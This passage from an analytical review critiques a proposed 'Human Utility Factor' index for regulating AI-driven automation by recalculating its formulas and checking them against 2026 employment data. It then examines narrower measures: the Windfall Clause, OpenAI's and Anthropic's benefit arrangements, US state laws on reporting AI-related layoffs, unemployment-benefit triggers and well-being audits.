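| Nordic | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.931 | 1.911 | 1.830 | 1.995 at about 29 hours | High automation beneficial |

Kandasamy concludes that redistribution matters more than the pace of automation. The same technology lowers HUF in the United States and roughly doubles it in the Nordic setting. But the American result conflicts with the paper's premise that a framework would be neither economically nor politically viable if its best level of automation were zero.

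The legal proposal has three limits:

| Limit | Whom it binds | What they would change |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on automated hours, at the level where HUF peaks | Industry | How much work to automate |
| A floor under the redistribution share | Government | Retraining and income support |
| A floor under employment coverage | Industry and government together | Hiring and access to work |

Kandasamy proposes an annex to the EU AI Act that would require closer oversight when a firm's planned automation would push the national HUF below a threshold. In principle, this supplies an indicator, a threshold, a trigger, an addressee and a lever. But the paper gives no value for the third limit, and the other two are only as reliable as the formula.

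### Redoing the sums

Recalculating with the published parameters gives American results within 1% of the paper's at 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours. The Canadian peak comes to about 1.36 and the Nordic peak to about 1.94, both slightly below the published figures. The first column has a clearer error. With no automation, starting inequality cancels out, so every country should score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, but the paper gives three different values.

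That starting score conflicts with the proposed "welfare floor" of 1.0. Kandasamy describes a HUF above 1 as better than before automation, but the situation before automation scores only 0.9025. A country that rose to 0.95 would be better off than before automation but still below the floor.

The components show what drives the American result:

| Automated hours | Gini | Agency | Wellbeing | Economic Stability | HUF |
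|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 1.134 | 0.972 | 0.599 |
| 40 | 0.421 | 0.165 | 1.268 | 0.994 | 0.207 |

HUF collapses because of lost time and lower wages, both of which are part of Agency. Economic Stability rises, even though the index is meant to warn that automation is destabilising the economy. Automating every working hour in the country adds about 1.1 points to a Gini coefficient of 41. That is less than the 1.8-point increase, from 40.0 to 41.8, that the companion paper *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) reports for the United States.

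Kandasamy holds employment coverage at 0.95 however much work disappears, so the formula leaves out job loss. Instead, everyone works a shorter week. If automation takes over 20 of 40 hours, each person works the other 20, but in practice half of them might keep their full-time jobs and the rest have none.

The gap matters because HUF would fall sharply if coverage fell. Coverage appears in both Agency and Economic Stability, so the index depends on its square. Suppose each automated hour also reduced coverage by one percentage point, an invented rate. At 20 hours, coverage would be 0.75, and Canada's score would drop from 1.36 to 0.85, below its score with no automation. Whether automation raises Canada's score therefore depends on a relationship that the formula leaves out.

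The redistribution floor has a larger error. It is supposed to be the lowest share at which a little automation starts to raise HUF, and Kandasamy's formula for it is:

minimum share = 1 − φ(1 − G₀) / [κδ + φ(1 − G₀)]

With the American parameters, the formula gives a threshold of 0.24. Kandasamy reads a threshold of about 0.42 off a graph of HUF and says it exactly matches the formula. The graph uses values of κ and δ from a simulation, which might explain the difference, but with the published κ of 0.02 the formula can't exceed 0.34, even if δ takes its maximum of 1.

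Neither figure follows from HUF itself. Kandasamy says the floor doesn't depend on the details of Wellbeing because Wellbeing equals 1 when there is no automation. But the floor depends on how fast each component changes from that point, not on its starting value. A road can begin at sea level and still climb steeply. If r is the redistribution share and the hours go equally to family and rest, the first automated hour changes HUF in the United States by a proportion of about:

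−(1 − r)/55 + 15r/224 + 0.066/40 − 0.012(1 − r)/(40 × 0.59)

The four terms are lost time, extra time for family and rest, higher output, and higher inequality. They add up to zero when r is about 0.20. The paper's formula omits the first two, which are by far the largest.

The HUF calculation also seems to have a misplaced decimal point. Kandasamy takes φ from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade. As a decimal that is 0.0066, but HUF uses 0.066, or 6.6%. If complete automation would raise output by more than Acemoglu estimated, as one could argue, then his estimate is not a ceiling for φ.

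| Method | Minimum redistribution share in the United States |
|---|---|
| Slope of the full HUF formula | 0.20 |
| Kandasamy's threshold formula | 0.24 |
| Kandasamy's reading of the graph | 0.42 |
| Kandasamy's threshold formula with φ at 0.0066 | 0.76 |

A country with a share of 0.30 could automate under the first two but would have to pause under the others. With the smaller φ, the formula also gives Canada a threshold of 0.74, so its share of 0.70 would no longer be enough.

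Kandasamy also expects very unequal countries to have a lower threshold, but the formula gives them a higher one. South Africa, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.63, would need a share of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the United States.

### What the simulated agents learned

Kandasamy tested HUF in a simulated economy with three decision-makers. The government sets a maximum level of automation and a minimum level of redistribution, industry decides how much to automate, and the population adjusts how it uses the time freed by automation. Kandasamy ran the simulation with two kinds of agents.

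The first kind of agent followed rules derived from the formula. Industry moved towards the number of automated hours that maximises HUF, and government set its floor at the calculated threshold, with some random error added. The agents ended up within 0.12 hours of the predicted optimum in the Canadian setting and 0.20 hours in the American one. Kandasamy treats this as validation, but agents designed to seek the formula's optimum would end up near it even if the formula were wrong about what benefits people.

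Even these agents didn't reproduce the headline results. In the Canadian setting, they settled on 5 to 6 automated hours and a HUF of about 1.1, compared with the headline 20 hours and 1.373. One reason is that the simulation caps the redistribution share at 0.55, because production supposedly collapses above that. The published Canadian and Nordic peaks use shares of 0.70 and 1.00. Kandasamy acknowledges that the cap prevents a full test of the Nordic setting, but it also prevents a full test of the Canadian one.

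The second kind of agent learned by trial and error over 330 runs, without seeing the predicted optimum. According to Kandasamy, HUF was the only reward, but Industry's reward rose from about −120 to about −20. HUF can't be negative, so the training must also have included some penalty or rescaling.

In the American setting, these agents automated 30 to 40 hours a week, although the formula recommends none. HUF reached 1.4 to 1.7. Wellbeing rose to between 2.0 and 2.4, while Agency fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Kandasamy interprets this as a "low-redistribution" outcome, in which people have plenty of free time but too little income to enjoy it, and concludes that governments must enforce the redistribution floor separately from the overall score.

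Enforcing the calculated redistribution floor of 0.24 would not have stopped the agents, because they were already redistributing more than that. Under the formula, Wellbeing can reach 2.0 only if the redistribution share is at least 0.37, and at 30 automated hours the share has to be about 0.50. Both shares are also far above the 0.10 of the American setting.

It isn't clear that wages fell too low either. Kandasamy takes an Agency below 1 as evidence that they did, but Agency is only 0.95 before any automation. If automation frees 35 hours and half of them go to family and rest, Agency drops to 0.65 even when everyone earns a living wage.

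The outcomes that Kandasamy recommends breach the wage floor of 85% of the original level. At the Canadian peak, wages are 72% of that level and Agency is 0.72. At the Nordic peak, wages are 59% and Agency is 0.66. Kandasamy describes Agency scores in this range as a failure when the learning agents reach them. With the published parameters, a separately enforced wage floor would stop automation at about 11 hours a week in all three settings.

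The formula makes this kind of result likely. Agency can never exceed employment coverage, and Economic Stability can rise by at most 6.6%. Only Wellbeing can grow much, so anyone who wants a high HUF will pursue free time at the expense of nearly everything else. A separate sweep of 75,000 combinations supposedly found a Canadian optimum with Agency above 1.1, which is impossible under the formula. The learning agents illustrate Goodhart's law well, and Kandasamy is right that a combined score can hide damage to one of its parts, though the part that needed protecting here was pay.

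### An index that deflates income twice

HUF describes a model economy, so Kandasamy developed a second index to track real ones. The Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index (GAGI) is intended as a stand-in for Economic Stability that anyone can calculate from public statistics:

GAGI = (1 − Gini) × real GDP per head ÷ consumer price index

Kandasamy then divides the result by its 2010 value, so each country starts at 1.0. But the formula adjusts for inflation twice, because it divides real GDP, which already has inflation removed, by consumer prices.

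If a country's prices have risen by 30% since 2010, its real GDP per head has grown by 10%, and its inequality hasn't changed, then its GDP per head in current money has gone from 100 to 143. Dividing 143 by 1.30 gives 110, so people can buy 10% more than before. GAGI divides by 1.30 a second time, which gives 0.85 times the 2010 level, a fall of 15%.

Kandasamy anticipates the objection. The price index used for GDP covers what a country produces, while the consumer price index covers what households buy, including imports. The two can diverge, as they did when energy prices jumped from 2021 to 2023, leaving households feeling poorer than GDP suggests.

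This is a good reason to use consumer prices, but it justifies correcting only for the difference between the two indices. If producers' prices in the example had risen by 25% and consumers' prices by 30%, GDP per head would be 137.5 in current money, or 106 after adjusting for consumer prices. The correction would lower the result from 110 to 106, not to 85.

Kandasamy says the obvious comparison has yet to be made, which is to divide GDP in current money by consumer prices only once, and expects inequality to matter much more than the choice of price index. The paper's American figures suggest otherwise. The rise in the Gini coefficient from 40.0 to 41.8 lowers GAGI by 3%, while the 24.6% rise in consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers it by about 20% by itself.

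This undermines the paper's main finding, that GDP per head has outpaced GAGI in every G7 country and that the gap has widened since 2022. Ordinary inflation would produce such a gap without any AI, and inflation was unusually high in 2022. Kandasamy does caution that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the change, and calls the suggested danger level of 0.85 "purely indicative". But a country with 1% real growth, 2% inflation and constant inequality would fall below that level in about 17 years while its people grew richer.

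GAGI is also a poor stand-in for Economic Stability, whose formula leaves inflation out. Inflation can therefore drive GAGI down while Economic Stability rises.

### What the 2026 employment data show

Even if the formulas were fixed, it would be unclear whether anyone could observe the harm. Kandasamy relies partly on the reasons American employers give when they announce layoffs. They cited AI for 4,247 job cuts in 2023, when counting began in May, and for 54,836 in 2025. From 2023 through early 2026, they attributed less than 4% of all announced cuts to AI. Employers also choose which reason to give, and "AI" may sound better to investors than falling sales.

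Payroll records are more reliable. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and found no widespread job displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

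Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, not the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the paper, calls the pattern descriptive and lists reasons for caution. The gap shrinks with controls for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in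 national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against interest rates as a popular alternative explanation. Responding to an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that AI was not the most plausible cause.

The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others.

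Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A weak economy, among other things, can also reduce youth hiring.

All of this is compatible with AI reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations while total employment holds up, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French treasury, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

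HUF would miss the most worrying pattern in these data. It has a single figure for employment coverage, with no breakdown by age, so a shortage of first jobs for 23-year-olds would not show up if the national average stayed stable. It also treats automation as displacing work, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where people mainly use AI to complement their own work. Kandasamy acknowledges this second limitation and proposes an extra term for it, but would leave the term at zero until researchers can measure it.

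### Why a national figure can't be assigned to one firm

Even if economists agreed on how much AI had reduced employment, a regulator would still have to decide which company had broken the law. Kandasamy would require a firm that wants to automate more to show that national automation stays below the ceiling. If a firm with 5,000 employees automates 10 hours of each person's week in a country with 30 million workers, the national average rises by about six seconds a week, so every firm could truthfully say that its own plans barely affect the average.

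Governments deal with a similar problem in pollution by giving each power plant a share of a national limit. This works because an inspector can measure each plant's emissions, which add up to the national total. Job losses don't add up this way. A bank that automates its call centre may win customers with lower fees and hire more staff, while a rival that uses no AI loses those customers, closes branches and lays off staff.

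Researchers face this difficulty even when they only want to estimate an effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't a promising method, but warn of several problems:

- Firms that adopt AI may already differ from the rest, for instance because they are growing faster.
- Data on who uses AI, and how much, are poor.
- A firm may stop hiring before it adopts AI, because it expects to need fewer people.
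- Adoption by one firm affects its competitors, suppliers and customers.

The French finding that firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms could therefore mean that AI has eliminated few jobs, or that the losses are at other companies. The comparison will also get harder as fewer firms go without AI. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI in early 2026.

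Automated hours are also hard to count. If a programmer finishes her work in half the time and then takes on twice as much, she still works 40 hours. An official could record 20 automated hours or none. For future research, Kandasamy suggests the number of robots per worker or the share of firms with language models as a proxy, but neither measures hours.

The limit on government is more promising because governments do control spending on retraining and income support. The United States spends 0.10% of GDP on programmes that help people into work, Sweden 1.27% and Denmark 2.05%. But Kandasamy gives no formula for converting such figures into a redistribution share, such as the 0.10 or 1.00 in the paper's settings.

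The share also changes meaning. In the Wellbeing formula, it is the proportion of freed hours that people spend with family or resting. In the simulation, it covers retraining and transitional work, and in the legal proposal, retraining and income support. A government could double its training budget and comply without giving anyone another hour with their children. The measure therefore has weak construct validity, though each version might be worth tracking separately.

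### What an explicit formula makes possible

HUF's errors are easy to find because Kandasamy published the formula, the parameters and the results. An economist who thinks κ is too small can propose another value and show how the result for Canada changes. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" can't be checked this way because it involves no calculation.

The formula also specifies several things that OpenAI and Anthropic leave open in their benefit clauses. The beneficiaries are a country's workers, the benefits are time, pay, equality, output and access to work, and the baseline is the same country before automation. Gains in one component can offset losses in another unless any component falls to zero.

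Some of these answers are hard to defend. HUF leaves out children, pensioners and people in other countries, and an AI system that discovered a cure for malaria would hardly change it. But critics can identify exactly what is missing and say what they would add.

Kandasamy says HUF "removes the measurement excuse" for not regulating AI's economic effects. It doesn't yet, because the minimum redistribution share could be anything from 0.20 to 0.76 depending on the calculation, and no regulator could defend a moratorium with a range that wide. A corrected version would need to let employment fall as automation rises, enforce the wage floor separately, and use data on how inequality responds. Governments could then use it to test their own retraining and benefit policies without having to work out which company was responsible for each lost job.

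## The case for narrower quantities: payment formulas, job-loss triggers and well-being assessments

The Human Utility Factor failed partly because nobody could assign a national welfare figure to one firm. A more modest approach attaches duties to things that people can already count. An accountant can establish a company's profits and a statistics office can publish the unemployment rate, and neither has to decide what makes a life go well. Some proposals would make companies pay once their profits reach a set level. Others would require reports or extra support when workers lose jobs. A third group calls for assessing how an AI system affects people's lives without reducing the answer to one index.

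### A share of extreme profits

The best-known payment formula for AI is the Windfall Clause. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. They compare a company's annual profit before tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates rise in brackets, like those of an income tax:

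| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

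0.01 × 2,412 + 0.20 × 2,320 = $488.12 billion

That is just under 10% of its profits. The clause requires far less from companies with smaller profits. If world output is $120 trillion, close to the current level, a company earning $200 billion donates $800 million, or 0.4% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues included these small payments to give the organisation that distributes the money some practice, and to make it harder for a company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

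The Windfall Clause has an indicator, several thresholds, a trigger and an addressee. Each company would sign a contract with the organisation that receives the money, so someone other than a shareholder would have a right to enforce the clause.

A company might sign because the promise costs little as long as a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They estimated the present value of the promise's expected cost at $649 million, using a discount rate of about 10% a year. A rate of exactly 10% gives a figure closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a leading technology company.

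The low expected cost also helps under company law, because courts judge directors' decisions by what they could have known at the time. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The grant would have been absurdly generous if the board had foreseen this gain, but it was reasonable in 2005.

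This reasoning also implies that the promise becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely. The expected cost is 20 times as high at a 20% chance as at 1%. No leading AI company is known to have signed, and the cheapest time for the current leaders to do so has probably passed.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits might be better overall. They argue for a private promise because a company can make one without waiting for a political majority, and because the money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. They also worry that a company could evade payment by moving profits to a subsidiary or spending heavily to keep reported profits low. A contract could cover all affiliated firms, or base the payment on the company's market value, which is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders. But a company whose payment depends on market value might owe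 money in a year when it made a loss.

Profit, like revenue, is a poor indicator of benefit. A company that earned 2% of world output from addictive games would owe as much as one that earned the same amount from medicines. The formula determines how much of an extreme gain the company must share, but it includes no charge for harm.

### Who would receive the money

If the $488 billion went equally to the 193 members of the United Nations, each would receive about $2.5 billion. With today's populations, that is more than $200,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than $2 per person in India. If it went equally to every person in the world, each would get about $60. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a future distribution scheme must settle, among other questions, whether to divide the money by country or by person and whether poorer countries should get more.

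Governments met the same difficulty when they wrote the law of the sea. Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) sets a payment formula for countries that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. A country pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it pays 1% of the value or volume produced, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year and stays there. For a site that produces $1 billion of oil a year, the country would pay $10 million in year six, $70 million in year twelve and $840 million in total over the first 20 years.

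The formula uses production instead of profit, so creative accounting matters less, but a country may owe money on a site that runs at a loss. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt.

Article 140 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires mining of the deep seabed beyond any country's continental shelf to be "for the benefit of mankind as a whole", which is almost OpenAI's wording. The article requires the International Seabed Authority to share the financial benefits equitably but gives no formula. The Authority's finance committee has considered ways to divide the money among countries, as well as a common fund that would spend it on shared purposes. Governments adopted the convention in 1982 and in 2025 were still negotiating how to share the benefits.

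Article 82 was easier to agree on because countries with wide continental shelves accepted the payments in return for recognition of their rights beyond 200 miles. A payment formula for AI might likewise be easier to negotiate if companies got something in exchange, such as clearer rules on liability. Article 82 fixes only what the paying countries owe, though, and the Authority still needs criteria for distributing the money.

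The convention also binds only the countries that join it. The United States has never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law. A Windfall Clause would have the same weakness if one leading company refused to sign.

### OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's shares

OpenAI once had a payment formula of its own. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI later reportedly agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have taken it above 600 times within ten years.

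In the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the OpenAI Foundation received 26%. Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how successful the company becomes. In a simplified case, investors put in $10 billion under a cap of 100 times, so they can receive at most $1 trillion:

| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
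|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is fairly successful, and much worse if AI produces the enormous profits the cap was designed for. OpenAI partly compensated for this by giving the nonprofit a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

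OpenAI also agreed to a numerical threshold for AGI in its contract with Microsoft. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology. OpenAI's Charter had defined AGI without a figure. The companies set one when Microsoft's money depended on the definition, but it measured earning power, so a system could reach it by selling advertisements, for example. Under a revised agreement in October 2025, an independent expert panel must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

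According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its stock to a new fund if stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the value triples, the total depends on how one counts the 50% steps. There are four steps if each is 50% of the baseline, which could bring the fund to 13%. If each is 50% of the value at the previous step, there are only two, and the fund could reach 9%.

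The fund doesn't have to wait for a windfall. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, 5% is $50 billion. Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI makes less stable. Ortutay reports that the founders have also promised to donate 80% of their wealth.

But the additional 2% is at the board's discretion, so nobody has to pay it when the threshold is reached. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, which makes it more flexible than a charity but leaves Anthropic in control. And the size of the contribution depends on Anthropic's share price. If AI put many people out of work while competition kept the company's value flat, the fund would not grow.

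### Asking employers whether AI cost the jobs

Several American legislatures have started with reporting, mostly by building on laws modelled on the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes three state laws and a federal bill that add a question about AI. The table also includes proposals for support that starts automatically.

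| Measure | Indicator | Value that starts the duty | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Employer's answer on whether AI is a cause | A layoff large enough to require notice | Tick a box | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Employer's answer on AI or other technology | A layoff large enough to require notice | Disclose the connection | In force since October 2026 |
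| California's SB 951 | Layoffs, relocations and terminations due to AI | A mass layoff or similar event | Give notice; the state publishes quarterly totals | Signed in September 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs | No minimum share of jobs | Report to the US Department of Labor | Bill in Congress |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on a firm's workforce | No minimum share of jobs | Report to the state | Awaiting signature in August 2026 |
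| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Unemployment rate | 8.5% | Pay benefits for up to 52 weeks | Draft bill, October 2026 |
| OpenAI's proposal for adaptive support | Measures of job displacement | For governments to choose | Expand benefits automatically | Policy proposal, April 2026 |

California's law takes effect in July 2027 according to Giella, but on 1 January according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026). The New York bill would apply to private employers, and in late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

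New York's experience is discouraging, because no employer filed a notice that cited AI in the year after the state added its question. Yet from January to November 2026, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all announced cuts.

The two counts cover different places and kinds of announcement, so they don't prove that anyone filled in the New York form dishonestly. But employers who readily cite AI to investors may avoid doing so on a government form, where it could lead to lawsuits or new taxes. The question is also vague. A company that loses customers, lays off a tenth of its staff and expects software to cover part of their work could defensibly answer yes or no. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going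 to be a checkbox" until officials give clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is compulsory.

Layoff notices also miss the reduced hiring of young people, which may be AI's main effect on jobs so far, because a firm that stops hiring files no notice. The Clarity Act could fill part of this gap. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version, says it will also provide data on hiring and retraining. Even those data might miss changes within jobs. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), experts think AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment.

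None of the reporting laws requires an employer to keep, retrain or compensate a worker because AI caused the layoff. They create an indicator but set no acceptance threshold for it. The indicator is still useful, because a legislature can't choose a sensible threshold for something nobody has counted.

### Support that starts at a set level

Under Senator Ron Wyden's proposed Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, workers could receive unemployment benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with a current standard of up to 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The trigger would apply whether AI, a banking crisis or a pandemic had cost them their jobs. It places the duty on government, which can meet it by paying the benefits.

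The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set the weekly benefit at no less than 75% of average weekly earnings in the worker's best recent quarter, unless the state's maximum is lower. That maximum must be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, so in a state where the average is $1,200, it could be as low as $800. With that maximum, someone who earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750, while a programmer who earned $2,000 would get $800, or 40% of her former pay. The bill would therefore replace a smaller share of pay for well-paid office workers, even though AI can do much of their work.

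Since 1970, the United States has used automatic triggers of this kind to extend unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. One of the programme's usual tests requires a state's unemployment rate to be at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years. If unemployment rises and then stays high, the state eventually fails this test and the extra weeks of benefits stop, even though jobs are no easier to find. An AI trigger that measured only recent changes would have the same flaw if automation caused a lasting rise in unemployment. Wyden's draft has a section on improving the existing triggers.

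The 8.5% threshold would start the longest benefits late. The national unemployment rate has reached that level in only four periods since 1948. In a labour force of 170 million, a rise from 4% to 8.5% would put about 7.7 million more people out of work. AI could eliminate most jobs in one occupation, or most entry-level jobs in several, without raising unemployment nearly that much. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, also argues that sweeping job losses would need other kinds of policy. Unemployment benefits help people while they look for work, but don't help much if employers no longer want their skills.

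The bill's second programme, Transition Wages, is meant for that problem. It would support workers displaced by AI while they study or retrain, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). To decide who qualifies, somebody would again have to determine whether AI caused the job loss. The United States ran a similar programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and officials had to certify that trade had contributed importantly to each group's layoffs. It would be harder to certify the contribution of software that a company uses in every department.

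Wyden's bill is one of a series in Congress, many of which would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Some also address who should pay. Wyden has proposed a tax on data centre operators. Supporters quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describe a tax on large technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers.

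AI companies have also proposed triggers, but without numerical thresholds. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested that governments choose measures of job displacement in advance, expand benefits and cash aid automatically when those measures cross a set level, and withdraw the extra help when conditions recover. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas sorted by how severe the disruption might become, from training grants to a national wealth fund, but gave no figures for where one scenario ends and the next begins. Companies may be right to leave these thresholds to legislatures, but in the meantime they can support automatic help without committing to the level at which it would start.

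American unemployment insurance already has a job-loss trigger for individual firms. State unemployment taxes usually rise for an employer whose former workers claim more benefits, so the employer can lower its rate by laying off fewer people. Officials don't need to know whether AI was involved. States cap the rate, so a firm already at the maximum pays nothing more for extra layoffs. A legislature worried about automation could raise that cap without defining AI. But this would also penalise firms that shrink because of a recession, and it wouldn't affect firms that stop hiring.

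### Assessments without a pass mark

Measures of jobs and profits leave out health, friendship, education and most other things people care about. Well-being assessments can include these. Some assessments cover a planned product, while others cover a project already in use or a policy document.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Duty that follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 (2020) | Surveys and other data on people's well-being | Developers choose indicators with stakeholders, collect data and revise the product | A set of indicators over time | None |
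| Impact-AI (2026) | Interviews about an AI project | Outside auditors examine its purpose, design and effects | Ratings and a public overview | None |
| Graph-GAP (2026) | The text of a policy document | Software scores sentences for missing evidence, mechanisms, governance and indicators | Gap scores and a priority list | None |

IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards. It covers twelve domains of well-being, including health, work, community, the environment and satisfaction with life. The developer of a tutoring app might ask pupils about their satisfaction with life and sense of belonging before they start using it, and again six months later. If test scores rose but pupils felt lonelier, the developer would see both results and could add group lessons.

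The practice adds some of the detail that a benefit clause lacks, because the developer has to identify who is affected, which goods count and what the situation was beforehand. But it doesn't specify how much loneliness is acceptable in exchange for better marks. A comparison over time also doesn't prove that the app caused the change, since pupils may become lonelier for other reasons as they get older.

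Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects*, look at systems after people have begun to use them, with a focus on projects that claim to serve the public or the environment. Their auditors come from outside the project and interview those involved about how they govern it, how they expect it to achieve its goal, what model and data they use, and what its social, environmental and economic effects are. The method draws on five criteria for AI in the public interest:

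- a public justification for using AI instead of an alternative
- equity in the system's purpose and design
- participation by the people affected
- technical safeguards, including accuracy and privacy
- openness to checks by third parties

Suppose a project uses AI to monitor peatlands, which store carbon. The auditors would ask whether the monitoring leads anyone to protect the land, how much energy the model uses, and whether local residents had a say. These questions would make an AI developer's claim that its system is "for good" specific enough to dispute.

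Züger and colleagues reject calculating a single net benefit for AI worldwide. They think people must weigh costs and benefits case by case, and they don't treat the public interest as a status that an audit can verify. Their method is therefore more cautious than the Human Utility Factor but harder to enforce. It offers no label and doesn't check legal compliance, and a project with a poor rating can continue unchanged unless a funder or public body decides otherwise.

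Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, scores a text instead of a system. The text is UNICEF's 2025 guidance on AI and children, which sets ten requirements for governments and businesses. Software rates 353 sentences from 1 (almost no gap) to 5 (an enormous gap) on evidence (E), mechanism (M), governance (G) and indicators (K), and the total is their average:

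GapScore = 0.25 × (E + M + G + K)

Meng found that indicators and mechanisms for accountability, cooperation between agencies and children's well-being have larger gaps than those for privacy. Rismani and colleagues found a similar imbalance in academic research.

However, a missing threshold counts as only a minor problem on this scale. A requirement with a defined indicator but no threshold or baseline scores 2 out of 5 for indicators. If it scores 1 on everything else, its total gap is 1.25, which is close to the best possible result even though an inspector couldn't tell whether anyone had complied.

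The priority list has a more serious flaw, because the paper defines readiness in two opposite ways. Meng multiplies the gap by (1 − readiness / 5). The paper first describes readiness as the extent to which existing tools can do the job, so a high score should mean that action is easy. But in its scoring table, 1 means that ready-made tools exist and 5 means that action is currently unfeasible or too expensive. With a gap of 4, a readiness score of 1 gives a priority of 3.2 and a score of 4 gives 0.8. Among tasks with the same gap, the list therefore puts the easiest first if scorers follow the table, and the hardest first if they follow the earlier description.

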